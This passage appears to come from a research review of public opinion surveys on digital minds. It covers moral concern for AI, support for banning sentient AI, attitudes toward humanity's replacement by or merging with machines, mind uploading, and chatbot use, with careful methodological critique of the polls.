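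The small effects on moral concern are hard to interpret. The moral questions were about robots and AIs in general, and one invented assistant is not evidence about them all, so someone with a settled view of how people should treat AI should have given about the same answer after either story. The average still shifted by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in experiment 1 and 0.3 in experiment 2.

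This shift looks like a response to a weak prompt, which is some evidence that part of the public had no settled view. But participants had just read about Corion and could reasonably have assumed that the questions were about AIs like it. If so, they were describing different machines, and the shift is a content effect. Asking separately about Corion and existing AI would show how much of the shift remained once people knew which machines each question covered.

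Autonomy also made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested it, while sentience did so in only one of three. Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans on advanced AI in experiment 2, lowered it in experiment 3 and had no effect in experiment 4.

### What people do when harm pays

People give up nothing when they answer a survey, so their answers may be a poor guide to how they would treat an AI if kindness required a sacrifice. Carter Allen, Joshua Lewis and Caviola tested this with an economic game, first described in the paper *Reluctance to Harm AI*. *Moral Concern for AI*, a later version of the paper, reports results from 498 US participants who played three rounds with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model.

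In each of three rounds, participants could harm the AI for a small bonus or leave it alone. The AI vividly simulated suffering when harmed and expressed gratitude when spared. Participants chose harm in 1.4 rounds on average, and became less willing to harm it as the game went on.

Few participants seem to have thought that the AI could really suffer. Caviola reports that they rated its capacity to suffer at 9.5 before the game and 15.1 afterwards, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (comparable to a human's). They tended to treat its pleas as pretence, but in more than half of all rounds they gave up money to avoid causing those pleas.

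The average of 1.4 is weak evidence by itself, since people choosing at random would have harmed the AI in 1.5 rounds on average. But women and older people harmed the AI less often, and people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy did so more often, so not everyone was choosing at random. It also makes more sense to compare the average with how often people would take the bonus if they didn't have to harm the AI to get it, and presumably almost everyone would take it.

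A participant can consistently spare the AI while doubting that it suffers. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the AI suffers, and would pay $2 to spare a being that certainly did. She should be willing to give up a bonus of up to 10 cents (0.05 × $2) in the game to spare the AI, even though she would truthfully say in a survey that it probably feels nothing.

Participants may also have spared the AI for reasons other than moral concern. Reading a long plea for mercy is unpleasant even if a program wrote it, and participants may not have wanted the researchers to think they were cruel. Either reason could also explain why they harmed the AI less in later rounds, once they knew how it would respond. A version of the experiment in which the AI responded to harm with equally tedious text that expressed no pain, or in which participants never saw the response, would help separate these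 motives from concern for the AI.

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), people played two classic economic games in which they could cooperate for mutual benefit or pursue their own interest. American participants cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, while Japanese participants cooperated equally with both.

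The American results from the two studies can both be right because the studies measured different things. A player who takes advantage of a cooperative program denies it a reward that it may have no use for, whereas a player in the harm game causes what looks like pain. Many Americans may be comfortable with exploiting a machine but not with hurting one. Respondents to Lima and colleagues' survey similarly opposed most rights for machines but wanted to protect them from cruelty. The Japanese results are a reason not to assume that people elsewhere make the same distinction.

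## Support for banning sentient AI

Some people may support a ban on sentient AI because they think nobody should build a machine that can be hurt, and others because they are afraid of it. Two careful surveys of US adults in 2024 seem to conflict on whether most people want a ban. Pauketat and colleagues found that 66% of the Ipsos sample in AIMS supported a ban on developing sentient AI. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whether governments should ban AI with subjective experience, 31% of the public agreed and 41% disagreed.

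Dreksler and colleagues showed each respondent seven statements about such systems, chosen at random from fourteen, so about 385 members of the public rated each one. Six of the fourteen were about whether anyone should build the systems.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban its development and deployment | 31% | 41% |
| Governments should discourage it | 41% | 27% |
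| Governments should encourage it | 24% | 48% |
| Developers should never build it | 41% | 31% |
| Developers should actively try to avoid building it | 44% | 26% |
| Developers should actively try to build it | 27% | 46% |

More people took the cautious side than the permissive side on every statement except the one about a government ban.

### Whether "ban" and "never build" are one question

Opponents of a ban on sentient AI outnumbered supporters by ten points, but people who agreed that developers should never build such systems outnumbered those who disagreed, also by ten points. If these are two versions of one question, the contrast suggests that many people had no view. Agreement differed by just over nine points between the two, with a sampling error of about seven points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

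However, a person could consistently agree with either statement and reject the other. Many people think that nobody should cheat on a spouse, but few of them want the police to enforce this. Someone could similarly think that building a machine that feels is wrong, but oppose a law against it because they distrust governments or doubt that a law would work. Someone could also support a ban but disagree that such machines should never be built, since a government can lift a ban once scientists understand the risks.

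The other statements suggest that people object more to outlawing these systems than to government involvement. Replacing "ban" with "discourage" raised agreement by ten points, about as much as replacing a government ban with "developers should never build". The second change made less difference among AI researchers, 15% of whom agreed with a ban and 17% that developers should never build these systems.

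By the limits for wording experiments, between 9% and 72% of the public would agree with only one of the two statements, that sentient AI should be banned or that developers should never build it. Each respondent saw seven of fourteen statements drawn at random, so about 175 members of the public must have seen both in the same list, and their answers could narrow this range. Those who rejected a ban but agreed that developers should never build sentient AI had a chance to notice the difference and still gave both answers. If many people did so, they probably treated the statements as two different questions.

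The AIMS statement reads "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" and does not specify who would impose the ban. Some respondents may read it as a proposal for a law, and others as a way of saying that nobody should make such machines.

### Why AIMS has two figures for 2023

In 2023, the AIMS team put the same statement to two separate samples. Support for a ban was 62% in the main survey and 69% in the supplement on AI safety. The Sentience Institute used the higher figure in its publicity that year.

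The gap is larger than sampling error, which is about four points either way. The most likely cause is the surrounding questions. Pauketat and colleagues framed the supplement around risk and safety rather than morality, which gave respondents a new reason to support a ban.

If the context caused the whole difference, between 7% and 69% of people would have answered differently in the other survey. This would not be a content effect, because the proposal was identically worded in both. The difference is therefore some evidence that part of the public had not already weighed the dangers, though a randomised experiment would give stronger evidence.

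Mixing the two surveys also makes support appear to fall, from 69% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. In the main survey, support appeared to rise steadily, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, though Pauketat and colleagues did not find the first increase statistically significant.

### Accounting for the difference between the surveys

The 2024 AIMS figure is 35 points higher than the 31% who supported a government ban in Dreksler and colleagues' survey. Changing the panel and counting method removes more than half of this difference.

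| Survey and statement | Who counts | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS 2024, Ipsos: global ban | People with an opinion | 66% |
| AIMS 2024, Prolific: global ban | People with an opinion | 57% |
| Dreksler and colleagues: developers should never build | People who took a side | 57% |
| Dreksler and colleagues: governments should ban | People who took a side | 43% |
| Dreksler and colleagues: developers should never build | Everyone | 41% |
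| Dreksler and colleagues: governments should ban | Everyone | 31% |

Nine percentage points of the gap between the two surveys come from the panel used to recruit respondents. Dreksler and colleagues recruited through Prolific, so it is fairer to compare their result with the AIMS Prolific sample, in which 57% supported a ban.

The answer options probably account for more. AIMS has no neutral option and leaves out people with no opinion. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 21% neither agreed nor disagreed with a ban and 7% did not know. Leaving out those who did not know raises support from 31% to 34%. Without a neutral option, support would be 43% if the neutral group split the same way as everyone else, 56% (almost the same as in AIMS) if they all leaned towards a ban, and 34% if they all leaned against it.

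We can also recalculate the AIMS figure to include people with no opinion. If 11% to 18% had no opinion on the ban, as was typical for AIMS questions about AI, then 47% to 51% of everyone in the Prolific sample supported it. In the more representative Ipsos sample, the range would be 54% to 59%, so the majority there does not depend on leaving these people out. It may still depend on the question having no middle option.

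When the panel and the method of counting responses are matched, 57% of respondents support a ban on sentient AI in one survey and 43% in the other. The remaining 14-point gap has a sampling error of six or seven points, so it is probably real but could be half as large.

Timing explains very little of the difference, since the two surveys were only about six months apart. If support rose steadily between the 2023 and 2024 waves of AIMS, it would have risen only a percentage point or two in those six months.

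Acquiescence is also a poor explanation. Both surveys asked people to agree or disagree with statements, so it can explain the gap only if it was stronger in AIMS. To raise support from 43% to 57%, about a quarter of AIMS respondents would have had to agree with the ban whatever they thought of it. Dreksler and colleagues' survey included both "try to build" and "try to avoid building", and widespread acquiescence would have raised agreement with both. But support for building was similar under either wording (27% agreed with the first and 26% disagreed with the second), as was opposition (46% disagreed with the first and 44% agreed with the second). These respondents were also from Prolific, so there is little reason to expect far more acquiescence in AIMS's Prolific sample. Acquiescence could still have raised the Ipsos figure.

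The key term may matter more, because subjective experience is broader than sentience, so Dreksler and colleagues asked about a broader ban. Someone who is comfortable with robots that can experience color, but not with robots that can suffer, should support the ban in AIMS and could oppose the broader one. The broader ban might also cover existing products. Some of the 18% who thought that some AI probably already had subjective experience might use a chatbot every day and not want governments to outlaw it. That concern can explain the answers of at most 18% of people, and probably far fewer.

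The word "global" could also affect support. Someone who thinks a ban is useless unless every country joins could support the AIMS statement, which calls for a global ban, but reject "Governments should ban", which leaves open whether all governments would act.

Finally, Dreksler and colleagues' respondents had other ways to express concern. Six of the fourteen statements proposed measures milder than a ban or a promise never to build such AI, such as regulation or safeguards. Over 99% of people who rated the ban must have also seen at least one of these. In the main AIMS survey, many of the policies listed alongside the ban would protect sentient AIs instead of restricting their development. Worried respondents may therefore have been more likely to support a ban in AIMS because it was one of the few ways to express their concern.

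A poll about AI in general, not sentient AI specifically, shows how much an alternative can matter. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that in June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters were asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful AI systems. Standards were chosen by 66% and the ban by 21%. These respondents had to pick one option, whereas Dreksler and colleagues' respondents could agree with both. Someone who prefers standards might still support a ban if it were the only proposal.

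On the same platform and with answers counted the same way, support for "never build" is 57%, which matches the AIMS figure for a global ban. The match could be a coincidence, since it depends on how neutral respondents lean. Another possible explanation is that many AIMS respondents agreed with the ban statement to say that nobody should create sentient AI, without having thought about whether they wanted a law. An experiment that randomly assigned people in one sample to one of the two ban statements and one of the two answer scales would test this directly.

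### Fear of sentient AI and concern for it

These surveys do not distinguish people who want a ban to prevent AI suffering from those who want one to protect humans. Pauketat and colleagues group bans with policies that might benefit sentient AIs, but most supporters do not seem to have had that benefit in mind. If they had, people who cared more about sentient AIs should also have supported bans more strongly, but the two attitudes were unrelated in 2021.

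In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who supported bans more strongly tended to see more risk of extinction and to show less concern for how people treat AIs. The researchers averaged support for bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, so the pattern may not hold for sentient AI alone. It is also an average tendency, so a minority could still support a ban out of concern for AIs.

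Other answers also suggest fear. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and only 14% disagreed. Yet 38% thought such AI would be able to behave more morally towards humanity, and 24% disagreed. These beliefs are compatible, because a being that can care about people may also be able to resent them.

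Danger may not be the only reason people support a ban, however. In the supplement, 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans, slightly fewer than the 69% who supported banning sentient AI. If people cared only about danger, they would probably not worry more about a machine with feelings than about one that could outsmart them. Some may find artificial feelings wrong or unnatural in themselves. Others may take "sentient" to mean self-aware and wilful, as in films, and so see the sentient machine as the greater threat.

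### Safeguards and regulation

Opinion is much less divided on measures short of a ban. Dreksler and colleagues' remaining policy statements gave these results for the public.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 85% | 4% |
| Developers should implement safeguards only once such systems exist or soon will | 60% | 28% |
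| Developers should never implement safeguards | 6% | 80% |
| Governments should pass regulation now | 66% | 17% |
| Governments should pass regulation only once such systems exist or soon will | 40% | 38% |
| Governments should never pass regulation | 13% | 70% |

The majorities that support safeguards now and oppose never regulating are large enough to hold despite the differences that complicate the results on bans. Both figures include neutral and undecided people in the total, so they would be larger if counted as AIMS does. Both would still be majorities if panels differed by nine points, as they did on the ban. Acquiescence can't explain them either, since it would also have raised agreement with never regulating. AI researchers, who were far more opposed to a ban than the public, also favoured safeguards now (68%) and rejected never regulating (78%).

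People may have agreed so readily partly because agreeing with the statement about safeguards committed them to so little. Dreksler and colleagues note that it did not specify what the risks were or who faced them. Some respondents may have had in mind protecting humans from a hostile machine, and others protecting the machine from pain. The statement also did not mention any downsides, such as slower progress or more expensive products.

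Answers about timing are less reliable. The statement about later safeguards included the words "but not before", so it contradicts the statement about safeguards now. Since 85% agreed with one and 60% with the other, at least 44% of people would apparently agree with both, allowing for sampling error. Most of them probably saw the word "safeguards", approved, and missed the condition. The statements about regulation contradict each other in the same way, but their minimum overlap is only 5%.

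## Replacement by digital minds and merging with machines

Surveys can ask about bans and safeguards on building digital minds, and also about what people would accept if such minds came to surpass humans. Digital minds might replace humanity, which is known as succession, or humans might merge with them. Very few surveys have asked whether either outcome would be acceptable. Many more have asked the separate question of whether people are afraid of AI.

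### Five futures that polls run together

Suppose that nobody with a biological brain is alive in the year 2500. An engineered virus may have killed everyone and left nothing that thinks. AIs may have seized power and wiped humans out. People may have chosen to have fewer and fewer children while digital minds took over their work and institutions, so that humanity ended without anyone being harmed. Or each generation may have added more machine parts to its bodies and brains than the last, until nothing biological remained. A person could be horrified by some of these histories and content with others.

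In a fifth future, biological humans are still around and share their society with people who have uploaded their minds to computers.

| Future | What surveys have asked the public | Does this cover acceptability? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction with no successor | How bad it would be, how likely it is, how much it worries them | Yes |
| Violent takeover | How much AI domination worries them | No |
| Peaceful succession | No direct question found | No |
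| Gradual merging | Whether to ban AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids | Partly, since the questions leave out where merging might end |
| A society with uploaded minds | Whether people should upload their minds, and whether a scientist who did so acted wrongly | Partly, since the questions leave out life alongside uploaded people |

No known poll directly asks whether peaceful succession would be acceptable, although one may exist. The closest question is in the 2023 AIMS supplement, where Pauketat and colleagues asked "Which universe is the better one" and offered "one without humans" as an answer. They took the question from a tweet by Hank Green, a science communicator, and put it late in the survey so it would not influence the answers about AI.

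The share of people who prefer a universe without humans doesn't show what people think of succession, because the question doesn't specify whether that universe contains digital minds, animals or nothing at all. Someone who prefers it may be imagining forests and whales, while someone who prefers a universe with humans may be comparing it with empty rock. The question also doesn't specify whether humans died out or never existed, which could affect answers because people who never existed have lost nothing.

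Surveys of experts also fail to separate these futures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. Much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

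Two researchers could both answer 20% even if one expects AIs to kill everyone and the other expects humans to live comfortably but without power. A researcher who would welcome a peaceful handover might leave it out of their estimate, because "severe" suggests a bad outcome. The answers also show only how likely researchers think these outcomes are, not whether they would accept them.

### What fear of AI measures

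In September 2026, 73% of US adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This concern does not mean that 73% reject replacement by digital minds.

Concern depends on how likely people think an event is as well as how bad they think it would be. Someone who finds the idea of digital successors appalling but is sure that AI will never be capable enough can truthfully say they are not concerned, while someone who would be happy for digital minds to succeed humanity in a thousand years may be very concerned that a badly designed AI will kill their children first.

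The threat may also come from something that leaves no digital minds to replace humans. When the same poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Since this 52% and the 73% concerned about human survival add up to 125%, at least 25% of Americans must be in both groups. They may have been thinking of a war or an engineered disease.

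A question about takeover is a little closer to asking about succession. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, 69% of 1,509 US adults were at least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans" in summer 2025. But "dominating" suggests that AIs would rule against people's wishes, so the answers are little guide to how people would feel about AIs that humans had freely put in charge. The scale also had three levels of concern and only one option for no concern, which may have raised the 69% figure.

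People can think that AI will probably cause human extinction, and give the issue low priority, without accepting that outcome. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not place AI among their top two issues. A few of them may not mind extinction. Others may expect it centuries from now, or think that no politician can prevent it.

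### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked directly how bad human extinction would be, in studies with a reported total of 2,507 members of the public and students. In the first study, 78% of 183 Americans called extinction bad when the only other option was "not bad". Participants also tended to rate reducing the risk as more important than other areas of government, such as education and health care (an average of 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4). So people can give extinction a high priority when a question mentions it, even if few would think of it when listing political issues.

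The main studies adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to test whether people find extinction uniquely bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then judged whether the greater difference was between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying.

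Going from no catastrophe to 80% of people dying adds four times as many deaths as going from 80% to 100%, so people who focus on the victims should think the first difference is greater. However, humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from extinction, so people who care mainly about the long-term future should think the second difference is greater. Schubert and colleagues describe people who gave the second answer as finding extinction uniquely bad.

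Randomly assigned groups read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression if it survived. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

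| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – |
| People die, reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| People die, utopia if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the increases are statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the US sample. Including participants who ranked the outcomes differently lowers the British figures from 23% to 19% without a prompt and from 77% to 67% in the utopia version, but the pattern remains.

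The utopia version produced a content effect because it changed what humanity stood to lose. The reminder is a more interesting test of whether people had a determinate view, because it only stated that humanity would have no future if it went extinct, which every participant presumably knew. Among all British participants, including those who gave unexpected rankings, 39% found extinction uniquely bad with the reminder and 19% without it. So at least about 20% would have answered differently with the other version, give or take eight points of sampling error.

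Part of this may still be a content effect. Participants also read in the reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members, which was relevant new information for anyone who had assumed that civilisation would collapse for good.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful thought might lead people to find extinction uniquely bad, partly because participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find it uniquely bad. This is weak evidence because it compares different people and doesn't measure how each person's answer changed with reflection. Among people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, and who had presumably thought about the subject a great deal, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt. But people who already held that view would also be more likely to take up the cause.

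### What this implies for judgments about successors

No version mentioned a successor, so the results are only indirect evidence about attitudes toward succession. When unprompted, most participants seem to have focused on the deaths. A peaceful succession would kill no one, so it would avoid the harm that bothered them most.

However, the sterilisation version also involved no killing, and British participants who read it were twice as likely to find extinction uniquely bad. With no deaths to think about, they may have paid more attention to the end of humanity itself. A peaceful succession could draw attention to the same loss.

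The effect of the utopia version is somewhat encouraging for supporters of succession, because if people care how good the future would have been, a happy digital civilisation might make up for much of what extinction destroys. But the utopia in the study was a human one, and participants also read that if everyone died, no humans would ever live again and all human knowledge and culture would be lost. Digital minds could preserve the knowledge and culture, and could perhaps be happy, but humans would still be extinct.

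A new experiment could test which of these losses people mind. Participants would read that everyone chose to stop having children and that humanity died out peacefully. They would then be randomly assigned to read that nothing replaced humans, that unfeeling machines carried on human science and art, or that happy, conscious digital minds carried them on. People who care mainly about knowledge and culture should think that either kind of successor improves the outcome. People who care about happiness should see an improvement only if the successors are conscious, and people who care only about humans should see no improvement.

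The researchers would also have to ask whether participants believed the description. Many of Allen and Caviola's participants did not believe what they read about a "digital human". A participant who doubts that digital minds can be happy would see the "happy" successors as unfeeling machines, and might reject them for that reason alone.

### The case for succession and the main replies

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an influential early case for succession in *Mind Children* (1988). He pictured intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit its culture and develop it further than biology allows. Parents usually hope their children will outlive them and do better than they did, and people could in principle feel the same about machines.

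Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that humanity should build a "worthy successor", an AI so superior to humans that we would want it to replace us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium where he made this case. Faggella suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity now carries it as a torch carries a flame. If AI could spread consciousness much further and experience kinds of bliss and moral value that humans can't imagine, he thinks we should consider letting it.

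Other supporters put more weight on intelligence or survival. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, wants to help the universe produce ever more intelligent systems and says he has no special loyalty to biological life. An essay in Scientific American argues that AI systems could travel between the stars and outlast them, and that humans should not be nostalgic about their own stage of evolution.

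Supporters of replacement also disagree about how it should happen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some, including Faggella, explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying humans but remain open to digital species replacing us. It cites Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI godhead, as an example of a more extreme position.

The most immediate objection is that AI may not be conscious. If it isn't, replacing humanity would put out Faggella's flame instead of spreading it. The title of The Trajectory's interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes succession conditional on consciousness. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* finds AI successors more acceptable if they are clearly distinct individuals, and also considers whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. An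 AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still study physics to make them better, but it might have no use for music.

A humanist reply in Vox argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This explains why people may reasonably prefer their own survival, just as parents may save their own child before a stranger's. But it doesn't show that a digital mind's happiness has no value, since that happiness would be valuable to the digital mind. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, made a similar point when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for putting humans first.

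Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue in *Human Extinction and AI* that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should preserve them from extinction. If a disaster such as an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction, they think it might be useful to have a successor that could preserve and hand down that value. On their view, this is not a reason to replace humanity before then.

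Faggella's argument also doesn't show that humans should disappear, because even if happy digital minds would be extremely valuable, humans might coexist with them. Moravec's comparison with children has the same gap, since parents don't have to die for their children to flourish. A supporter could reply that humans would compete with digital minds for resources or hold them back, but nobody knows whether this would be true in the distant future. In an interview with Faggella, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes as the "successor" a wiser, AI-powered civilisation, which could presumably include humans.

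### Whether most people reject succession

Faggella told a critic at his symposium that the room was probably the only one in the country where most people disagreed with the critic. Vox likewise reports that most people are definitely not okay with humanity's replacement. Both claims are probably right, but they are impressions, not survey results.

The best indirect evidence on attitudes toward replacement is that about half of Dreksler and colleagues' public sample opposed autonomy for AI with subjective experience, while a third supported it. Digital minds could hardly run the world without such autonomy, so people who oppose it should also oppose a handover. They might make an exception if humans were dying out anyway, because nobody would be left to control the AI. People who support autonomy may also oppose a handover, since they can want AIs to be free without wanting them to replace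 humans.

A majority in the AIMS supplement supported banning AI smarter than humans, which also suggests opposition to being replaced by digital minds. But many supporters may have been worried about an AI that turns on its makers, and might answer differently about a successor they knew to be kind. The 78% of Americans who told Schubert and colleagues that human extinction would be bad had not read about any successor.

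Most people would therefore probably say no if a survey asked whether it would be acceptable for digital minds to replace humanity. Nobody knows how large that majority would be, or how much of it would remain if the survey specified that the successors were conscious, that nobody died early and that people had agreed to be replaced. Rees's views, and those of Lavazza and Vilaça, depend on such conditions, so they would struggle to answer a plain yes-or-no question, and some members of the public might too.

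### AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids

Support for banning the technologies involved in merging with machines is at least as high as support for banning sentient AI, even though merging may seem less threatening than being replaced by digital minds, because people would become part of whatever came next. Participants in Ladak and Caviola's experiments also attributed more feeling to a friend whose neurons had gradually been replaced with chips than to any AI built from scratch.

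The 2021 figures below come from Pauketat and colleagues. The 2023 supplement figures for enhanced humans and hybrids come from Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. All of these figures exclude people with no opinion.

| Proposed global ban | AIMS 2021 | AIMS 2023 supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI | 58% | 69% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 63% | 71% |
| Robot-human hybrids | 65% | 72% |

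As with the ban on sentient AI, the supplement's focus on risk may account for much of the increase.

The survey also left "AI-enhanced humans" and "robot-human hybrids" undefined. Taken literally, the terms could cover someone with an AI-powered hearing aid or prosthetic limb, and perhaps anyone who relies on a smartphone to remember things. Sentience Institute presumes that respondents had more futuristic cases in mind, such as the cyborg police officer in *RoboCop*, but acknowledges that this is unclear.

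A respondent could have a definite view that the question fails to capture. Many humanists accept technology that repairs the body but object to technology that augments it, a position that Vox illustrates with a recent encyclical by Pope Leo. Someone with this view could support the ban if they took "enhanced" to mean better than healthy, but would oppose it if they thought the word included medical devices such as hearing aids. A survey that asked separately about a hearing aid, a memory implant and the replacement of healthy neurons would show which kinds of technology people accept.

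Some respondents may not have been thinking about merging. Support for the three bans in the supplement differed by only three points, even though the technologies are very different. Sentience Institute warns that support for bans on integration may reflect a general sense that all advanced AI is risky. It also suggests that people may want to protect abilities they see as uniquely human, or may prefer things as they are.

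A poll by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked US adults how the "co-evolution" of humans and AI would change essential human traits. Of the respondents, 41% expected changes for better and worse in fairly equal measure, 25% expected changes mostly for the worse, and 9% expected changes mostly for the better. Another 5% expected little or no change, and 20% did not know.

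Pessimists outnumbered optimists by almost three to one, but respondents were asked for a forecast, which doesn't show whether they approve of the change. A pessimist who expects AI to make people worse at concentrating may accept that in exchange for better medicine, and an optimist may still object to people changing their nature. "Co-evolution" can also mean only that people adapt to chatbots, as they did to calculators, without putting machines in their bodies.

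### Mind uploading

Sentience Institute reports that 59% of Americans opposed mind uploading in the 2023 supplement. Two questions in the supplement could have produced this figure. One asked whether respondents supported humans using advanced technology to upload their minds into computers. The other began with the arguments that uploaded humans might use fewer resources, live longer and be more intelligent, but that they might no longer be truly human and might neglect the real world. Respondents then placed themselves on a scale between these positions. The two versions could easily have produced different results, because someone who had never heard of uploading would have had to come up with their own arguments to answer the first question.

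Psychologists have studied moral attitudes toward uploading in more detail. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues had 952 participants across four studies read about a scientist who uploads his own mind. Tiny machines replace his neurons one by one and copy their functions to a computer. When they have finished, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants judged statements such as "The scientist should be punished for what he did".

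In one experiment, 160 visitors to a Finnish library read a story in which a scientist's mind was transferred into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Approval did not differ significantly between the four versions. In another experiment, with 221 participants, approval did not differ significantly according to whether the scientist's heart stopped along with his brain, or whether the story described how he felt afterwards.

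Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people object to the transfer itself and not to where the mind ends up, but their experiment was too small to establish this. Only about 40 people read each version, so a comparison between two versions would usually have missed any difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. Descriptions of the artificial assistant Corion affected moral concern by less than that, and larger experiments could detect most of those effects.

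Participants' approval of mind uploading varied more with their temperament and experience than with the version they read. Science fiction fans approved more, while people who put a high moral value on purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to approve less. But in the final study, of 303 Finnish students, these three traits together explained only about 9% of the variation in approval.

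The researchers also report that people who condemn suicide are more accepting of uploading, and infer that people see uploading as a way to extend life instead of ending it. However, they say that higher scores on their suicide scale mean more approval of suicide, and people with higher scores approved of uploading more. If they describe the scale correctly, people who condemn suicide were less accepting of uploading. People who were more anxious about death did approve of uploading more, which fits the life-extension interpretation better.

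In a later study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) gave a similar story to 1,007 English speakers on Prolific. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among people who did not believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among those unsure and 3.91 among believers. The overall average was therefore about 4.2, just above the midpoint. About 65% of the sample were atheists or agnostics, but a more religious sample would probably still average close to the midpoint, since even believers in an afterlife did.

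The experiments and AIMS asked about different things, which may explain why approval was near the midpoint in the experiments while 59% opposed uploading in AIMS. Participants in the experiments judged one scientist who risked his own life, and many people think adults are entitled to do that, even if they disapprove of the choice. AIMS asked about humans uploading their minds in general, which could change society for people who never chose it. The story in the experiments also said that the scientist woke up in the computer, while AIMS respondents could reasonably worry that an upload would be only a copy and the original person would be dead.

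*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo et al., 2021) analysed the same 1,007 people and found that those who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, viewed uploading more favourably. Psychopathy did not have this association. The researchers say the result supports concerns that antisocial people would be disproportionately likely to adopt the technology. This goes beyond their evidence, because participants judged someone else's upload, and people can approve of a choice they would not make themselves.

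None of these studies asked whether people would accept uploaded minds as fellow members of society. Someone could defend the scientist's right to upload himself and still not want him to vote, keep his job or own his house for the next thousand years. AIMS respondents thought exact digital copies of human brains deserved more moral concern than other types of AI, but an upload who never died could keep wealth and power indefinitely. A survey could test how much that prospect affects acceptance by describing the same uploaded person with and without a limit on how long they could hold property or office.

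## Chatbot use, persuasion and change over time

A person's views about digital minds may change because they use chatbots, hear other people describe AI in human terms, or encounter arguments for a different view. These influences often occur together, since a chatbot can describe itself in human terms and argue its own case to its user. Experiments can separate them, but most have measured only immediate effects.

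### Using chatbots

Colombatto and Fleming found that the more their 300 respondents used ChatGPT, the more likely they were to attribute consciousness to it, according to the University of Waterloo. The university also quotes Colombatto as saying that "a conversation alone" can lead people to think an AI has a mind, but the study didn't test the effect of a conversation. Respondents reported their usual AI use, read a short description of ChatGPT and then rated it, according to Live Science.

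Talking to ChatGPT may make people see more consciousness in it. But people who already suspect it is conscious may enjoy talking to it more, and so use it more. Or a trait such as a strong desire for company may lead people both to use chatbots and to see minds in them. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

A year later, Colombatto and colleagues asked separately how often people used three kinds of AI, with eight answer options from "never" to "more than once a day". Each step up in chatbot use was associated with a consciousness rating 0.3 points higher on the 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. At that rate, the most frequent users would rate ChatGPT about 2 points higher than people who had never used a chatbot, or about 11 points higher at the top of the margin of error. For social AI, such as the companion app Replika, each step was associated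 with a rating 4.5 points higher, or about 31 points between "never" and "more than once a day".

Respondents were rating ChatGPT, so it would be odd if using Replika changed their opinion of ChatGPT much more than using chatbots like ChatGPT did. People who readily see minds in machines may instead be drawn to companion apps. But companion apps also talk more about feelings, and users may generalise from them to other chatbots.

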